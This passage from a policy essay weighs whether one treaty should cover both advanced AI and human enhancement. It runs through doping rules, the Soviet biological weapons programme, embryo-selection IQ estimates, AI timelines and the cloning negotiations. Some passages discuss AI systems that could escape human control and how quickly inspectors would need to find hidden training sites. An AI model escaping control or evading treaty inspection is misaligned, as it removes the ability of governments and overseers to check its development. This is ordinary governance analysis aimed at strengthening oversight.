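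The Enhanced Games, a 2026 competition in Las Vegas, showed another limit of the sporting ban. The organisers let athletes use drugs that WADA forbids and offered bonuses of up to $1 million for beating world records. They could do this because the anti-doping code is a condition of entering certain competitions and does not stop anyone from starting a new one. Sports bodies could respond mainly by excluding people, as World Aquatics, which governs swimming, had decided in 2025 to do to anyone who took part in such an event.

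In a trial that the organisers arranged in 2025, the Greek swimmer Kristian Gkolomeev took the drugs and beat the official 50-metre freestyle record by 0.02 seconds. But he also wore a type of swimsuit that World Aquatics forbids, so nobody can tell how much the drugs helped.

The threat of exclusion works when people want what they would be excluded from. An athlete who hopes to compete in the Olympics has a good reason to avoid the Enhanced Games, while a retired athlete has much less to lose. A clinic that can attract customers worldwide without belonging to any professional body would also have much less to lose.

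### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention has even weaker checks. Since 1975 it has banned its members from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of breaking the ban can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its biological weapons programme, partly through a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected a weapons accident, but some respected Western scientists found the official story plausible, and nobody had the right to inspect the site.

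Much stronger evidence came in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain. In 1992 Russian president Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed. It had employed tens of thousands of people, far more than a company needs to train an AI model. A plan that relies on whistleblowers may therefore fail for years in a closed society, even if it works well in an open one.

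The lack of inspections also made it difficult for honest countries to reassure others. The United States had given up its biological weapons in 1969, but it had no agreed way to prove that it had. Ken Alibek, another senior Biopreparat scientist who later defected, recalled that he and his colleagues believed the Americans were secretly continuing their program.

Inspections might not always have revealed a weapons programme, because much of the equipment for growing bacteria can make either vaccines or weapons. Countries spent years negotiating an inspection system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. It argued that inspectors would probably miss violations while exposing the secrets of honest companies and defence laboratories. Negotiators of an AI treaty would face the same objection, so they would benefit from testing ways to protect secrets before they need them.

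### How much cheating could the world tolerate?

A rule can be useful even if some people break it. The world could tolerate many violations of a rule on memory drugs, because most of the harm would fall on the users, who could usually stop taking them. Unfair advantages in examinations or sport would matter to the people who lost, but examiners and sports bodies could make their own rules.

The world could tolerate some cheating on a ban on heritable editing, even though it could seriously harm the children involved. Even 1,000 forbidden births a year would be too few to change the species or give any country much power. A government that wanted a large advantage would need far more births and about twenty years. That would give others time to notice, and even a programme as secret as Biopreparat might not stay hidden that long.

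Enforcement should therefore focus on clinics and companies. If governments punished parents or stigmatised edited children, families would hide the edits from their doctors, who might then miss an illness that other edited children also had. A rule that stopped nine out of ten clinics and brought children edited at the others into medical care would be worth having.

The world might not be able to tolerate even one successful violation if it produced an AI system that could escape human control. Inspectors would need to find a hidden site before it could finish training a dangerous model, but they wouldn't have to account for every chip. Suppose a model became dangerous at 10²⁷ training operations and the largest site a country could hide had 10,000 chips. Inspectors would have almost eight years to find it. If better methods reduced the necessary computing tenfold, they would have less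 than ten months. A treaty would have to lower its limit on training computation as methods improved, and keep it far enough below the danger level to give inspectors time to find hidden sites.

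## One agreement for both technologies, or two?

A single agreement would have to work on two different timescales. Inspectors might have only months to find a hidden AI site, while doctors may need decades to learn whether an edited embryo has grown into a healthy adult. Some people still want to link the two technologies, often because they hope that smarter or kinder people would handle AI better. Whether enhancement could help in this way depends on how much it can achieve and how soon.

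### What embryo selection can add

Companies already sell embryo selection for intelligence, so it gives the best idea of what genetic enhancement could do in the near future. Researchers compare the DNA and test results of hundreds of thousands of people to find DNA letters that are slightly more common among those with high scores, and give each letter a small weight. A clinic then reads the DNA from a few cells of each embryo and adds up the weights to get a total called a polygenic score. It transfers the embryo with the highest total.

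Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, estimated how much this might raise IQ. They assumed that the predicted IQs of one couple's embryos would follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 7.5 points, so about two-thirds would lie within 7.5 points of the couple's average. The average gain from choosing the best of *n* embryos, rather than a random one, is then:

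Gain = *i*(*n*) × 7.5

Here *i*(*n*) is how many standard deviations the best of *n* embryos is typically above the average. It is about 1.54 for ten embryos and 2.51 for a hundred, so the gains are 11.5 and 18.8 points. The extra ninety embryos add only about 7 points because each new embryo is less likely than the last to beat the best so far.

*Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post about the paper, calls the 7.5 figure conservative because siblings' IQs usually have a standard deviation of 7 to 11 points. But some of the difference between siblings isn't genetic, and predictors detect only part of the genetic difference. Some early predictors also looked better than they were because, as Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* explains, they picked up genes that happened to be common in well-off families, whose children did well for other reasons.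 Researchers can check for this by testing whether a predictor works between siblings who grew up in the same home.

By 2026 one company had tested its predictor on more than 4,600 pairs of British siblings. It reported an effect within families equivalent to a correlation of about 0.45 with general mental ability. Siblings' scores vary less than strangers', so this implies that predicted IQ would have a standard deviation of about 4.8 points (15 × 0.45 × √½) among a couple's embryos. The table compares the gains.

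| Embryos to choose from | Gain with Shulman and Bostrom's 7.5 | Gain with 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 points | 3 points |
| 5 | 9 points | 6 points |
| 10 | 12 points | 7 points |
| 100 | 19 points | 12 points |

Even the lower figures may be too high. The siblings took a test with only 13 questions, and the company adjusted its result upwards to correct for the test's imprecision. Without that adjustment, choosing from ten embryos would add about 6 points. The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* models the same choice more sceptically, using a heritability within families of 14%. If that figure is right for intelligence, even a perfect predictor would add only about 6 points. The company's predictor also works less well for people without European ancestry. Among African Americans, for example, it works about two-thirds as well.

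Parents would have trouble checking any of this. The company has not published its formula. Live Science (2026) reports that there is no agreed standard for when such predictions are accurate enough to use, and that little compels companies to be open about the science behind them.

Most couples also have far fewer than ten embryos. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* puts the typical number at around five per round of IVF, and some of those fail to implant or miscarry. Using 2016 predictors, it estimated a gain of about 3 points from ten embryos but only 0.4 to 0.7 points for two groups of real patients. To produce a hundred embryos to choose from, doctors would probably have to make eggs from skin cells. Japanese scientists did this with mice in 2016, according to *The Ethics of Genetic Cognitive Enhancement* (de Araujo, 2020), but nobody has started a human pregnancy this way.

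### When the children would grow up

If a doctor selected an embryo in December 2026, the child would be born in about September 2027 and turn 18 in 2045. After a first degree and a doctorate, he or she would begin independent research in about 2054, aged 27. A prodigy might start ten years earlier.

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to its *Research acceleration* (September 2026). The child would then be six months old. This is a company's target, not a neutral forecast. In July 2026, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected the first general AI system in October 2032, when the child would be five.

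Slower forecasts don't change the order much. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) uses a demanding definition, under which AI must outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical job. Assuming such AI arrives before 2100, the median date is 2050 among the expert panel and 2047 among people with a strong forecasting record. Even in 2050, the child would probably still be a student. Faggella's expectation that AI and cognitive enhancement will both become workable between 2040 and 2060 therefore looks reasonable for enhancement but late for AI.

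Enhancing adults would avoid waiting for children to grow up, but no drug or implant yet comes close to turning an ordinary scientist into a great one. Enhanced researchers are therefore unlikely to help with advanced AI unless AI development stalls or governments stop it.

### Halting AI to raise human intelligence

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want governments to stop developers from building superintelligence. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, they suggest using the years or decades of a halt to produce more intelligent people, who might then work out how to make superintelligence safe.

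Yudkowsky and Soares think the problem of making a superintelligence safe is probably solvable, but that today's researchers can't reliably tell a correct solution from one that only seems correct. Alchemists who believed they had learned to make gold were in a similar position, but their errors rarely hurt anyone else, while a mistaken belief that a superintelligence was safe could kill everybody. Yudkowsky and Soares don't think an AI could solve the problem instead, because an AI clever enough to do so would already be dangerous, and people couldn't check its answer. They hope that enhanced researchers, a step or two beyond Einstein, would notice when they were fooling themselves. These researchers would still have ordinary human feelings, which makes them easier to trust than a machine with an unfamiliar kind of mind.

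Selecting among ten embryos would do little to produce such people. If it raised the average by 7 points, about 57 of every 10,000 selected children would have an IQ above 145, instead of 13 or 14. American parents already have nearly 5,000 children a year who will score that high. The plan needs something much more powerful, such as editing many genes at once or iterated embryo selection, which Shulman and Bostrom describe. In iterated selection, scientists would choose the best embryos, turn their stem cells into eggs and sperm, combine these to make new embryos, and repeat. Each round might take six months or less, so scientists could complete many generations before anyone gave birth. But *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* warns that the technique may not be feasible for decades. A commenter on *Then maybe we should enhance human intelligence* thinks people could make "supergeniuses"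 in five to eight years, but even those children would not begin research until about 2060.

The halt might therefore have to last more than thirty years, and Baker and colleagues doubt that inspectors could prevent violations indefinitely. If better methods each year halved the computing needed to train a dangerous model, a training run that now takes 10²⁷ operations would take less than 4 × 10¹⁸ after 28 years, and one of today's leading chips could complete it in under three hours. Scher and colleagues propose research limits to slow such progress, but the limits would have to work for a generation.

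People with enhanced intelligence could also be better at building forbidden AI, or could use their abilities to gain power. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge the second danger, and want the enhanced researchers to be visibly altruistic, to become more intelligent only gradually, and to work in a well-designed institution. They are also unsure that the plan would succeed, and want people to pursue several others.

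Banning both AI development and enhancement would close off one possible way to end the AI halt safely. An AI treaty that relied on this plan would need at least some countries to permit enhancement. But countries could start the halt without agreeing about enhancement. Yudkowsky and Soares say that people who reject their plan can still help to shut down frontier AI and argue about enhancement later. Once the halt began, one country could allow enhancement under its own laws while its neighbours prohibited it.

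### Would kinder people cooperate more?

In a 2008 article, the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu warned that cognitive enhancement would increase the number of people able to build terrible weapons. In *Unfit for the Future* (2012), they argued that humanity may need moral enhancement to survive its own technology.

Persson and Savulescu argue that because humans evolved in small groups, people tend to care most about their relatives, their friends and the near future. People also feel more responsible for harm they cause directly than for harm they fail to prevent, and a million distant deaths don't move them a million times as much as one. These tendencies did limited damage when nobody could kill more than a few people at a time. Now a small group might cause a catastrophe, and billions of people can damage the climate while each does almost nothing wrong. Persson and Savulescu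 doubt that moral education can change people quickly enough. As well as moral education, they would support research into drugs or genetic changes that strengthen altruism and the sense of justice.

This proposal presupposes much of the cooperation it is supposed to create. If one country made its leaders more trusting and its rival did not, the rival could exploit them. Each country would therefore want both to enhance their leaders at the same time, and would want to check that the other had done so. Arranging that is at least as hard as agreeing on AI directly. The leaders who most needed the treatment would also be the least likely to want it. Persson and Savulescu recognise that morally imperfect people would have to introduce moral enhancement and use it wisely.

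They could reply that a few willing people or countries might cooperate first and persuade others by example. This works poorly in an arms race, where a country that holds back by itself may lose everything. It could work for charity or climate policy, where a few generous countries do some good even if no others join.

No treatment clearly makes people fairer to outsiders, either. In experiments that Carsten De Dreu and colleagues published in 2010, the hormone oxytocin, which had once looked promising, made men more cooperative towards their own group and readier to defend it against a competing one. Later researchers have had trouble reproducing some of oxytocin's effects on trust. A drug that strengthened loyalty to one's own country could make an AI treaty harder to reach.

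Countries have also reached some difficult agreements without moral enhancement, including those on nuclear testing and the ozone layer. The moral-enhancement argument may justify more research, but it is no reason to delay an AI agreement or to include enhancement in it.

### When AI designs the gene editors

AI also affects enhancement more directly, by speeding up the research. A gene editor is built around a protein, a chain of molecules called amino acids, whose order determines what the protein does. An AI model can learn patterns from many natural proteins and then propose new chains, which scientists make and test. In 2024 the Californian company Profluent released an editor it had designed this way, which worked in human cells.

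Origin Genomics is also testing AI-designed editors. According to NPR, it uses fibroblasts, which are connective tissue cells, and stem cells made from adult skin or blood. When reporters visited, the cells that the editor had entered glowed a lighter green under a microscope. The company's chief executive called this "the very first step", since an editor must also make the right change and no others. AI can supply more designs to test, but it can't shorten the decades needed to learn whether edited people stay healthy.

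A much more capable AI might have a larger effect. In a paper on policy, Bostrom and colleagues expect superintelligence to speed up research in general, including medicine, and perhaps to make very long lives possible. If they are right, decisions about AI could determine which enhancements become available, whatever countries had agreed about embryos.

A halt on AI could slow enhancement for the same reason. ESM3, a protein-design model that EvolutionaryScale released in 2024, can't write software or plan a cyberattack, but training it took slightly more computing than the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would allow. Yudkowsky and Soares think AI focused on biotechnology might help their plan, so they would presumably want an exception for such models. Negotiators could include that exception in an AI treaty without deciding whether anyone may enhance a child. But they would need biologists'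 advice, since a model that designs useful proteins might also help someone design a toxin.

### The risk of putting both in one treaty

The United Nations negotiations on human cloning show how a combined agreement could fail. In 2001 France and Germany asked the UN to negotiate a treaty against cloning babies, which almost every government wanted to prohibit. But the United States and many others insisted that the treaty also ban cloning embryos for research, which Britain and several other countries allowed. After more than three years, governments gave up on a treaty and settled for the nonbinding declaration that Kaan and colleagues criticise. The General Assembly passed it in 2005 by only 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions.

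An AI treaty that included embryos could fail in the same way. Suppose there is a 50% chance that countries can agree on AI and an independent 30% chance that they can agree on enhancement. A treaty that needs both agreements has only a 15% chance. In *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares advise that "nothing should be packaged with the survival of humanity except the survival of humanity". They are writing about which values a superintelligence should have, but the advice applies just as well to adding embryos to an AI treaty.

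Negotiators sometimes combine subjects to make agreement easier. Suppose an AI limit is worth 5 to one country but −1 to another, while a standard for fertility clinics is worth −1 to the first and 3 to the second. Each country would reject one of these as a separate agreement, but a combined agreement would give the first a net gain of 4 and the second a net gain of 2. For this to help, the country reluctant to limit AI would have to strongly want the fertility clinic standard. The American and Chinese governments have shown no sign of that, and either could more easily offer the other access to chips or lower tariffs.

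Public opinion on enhancement may also change too much for a treaty to fix the rules now. *Iterated embryo selection* collects older polls in which 13% to 28% of people approved of testing embryos for intelligence. It notes that approval of IVF was similarly low before the first IVF baby was born in 1978, and rose sharply afterwards. If views on embryo selection changed in the same way, governments would want to revise the rules on it without reopening an agreement on superintelligence.

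The two subjects also need different experts and different timetables. Embryologists and doctors can judge an edit, while checking an AI agreement takes people who understand chips and data centres. If the length of task AI can complete kept doubling every four months, it would double fifteen times in five years. By then, the first children born under a new rule on embryo editing would only just have started school. A shared review every five years would be far too slow for AI, while one every few months would give the people overseeing embryo editing almost nothing new to discuss.

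De Araujo argues that human enhancement alone is too broad to treat as one ethical question. Someone might accept a drug for memory but not for strength in sport, or accept both and oppose any genetic change. Gene editing and embryo selection also raise different problems, because editing alters an embryo while selection chooses which child will exist. If treating these questions as one can confuse them, adding advanced AI would probably make the confusion worse.

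### What a common forum could usefully do

A few subjects, such as AI models that design proteins, do belong to both fields. AI specialists can estimate what such a model might do, and biologists can judge how useful or dangerous that would be. A joint group could advise the body running an AI agreement on which of these models to exempt.

Many brain implants use AI software to interpret signals from nerve cells, and a company could change that software overnight while the electrodes stayed in the patient's head. Someone assessing an implant therefore needs to understand both the surgery and the software. Countries could share reports of failures through one channel and still decide separately who may have an implant.

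A scientific panel could also report every few years on how progress in one field affects the other. If adult enhancement suddenly became practical, for instance, governments planning how to end an AI halt would want to know. The same forum could discuss Faggella's question of what humanity should become, and the discussion would probably be more open if no country risked losing a vote. None of this work requires the power to block an AI agreement over disagreements about embryos.
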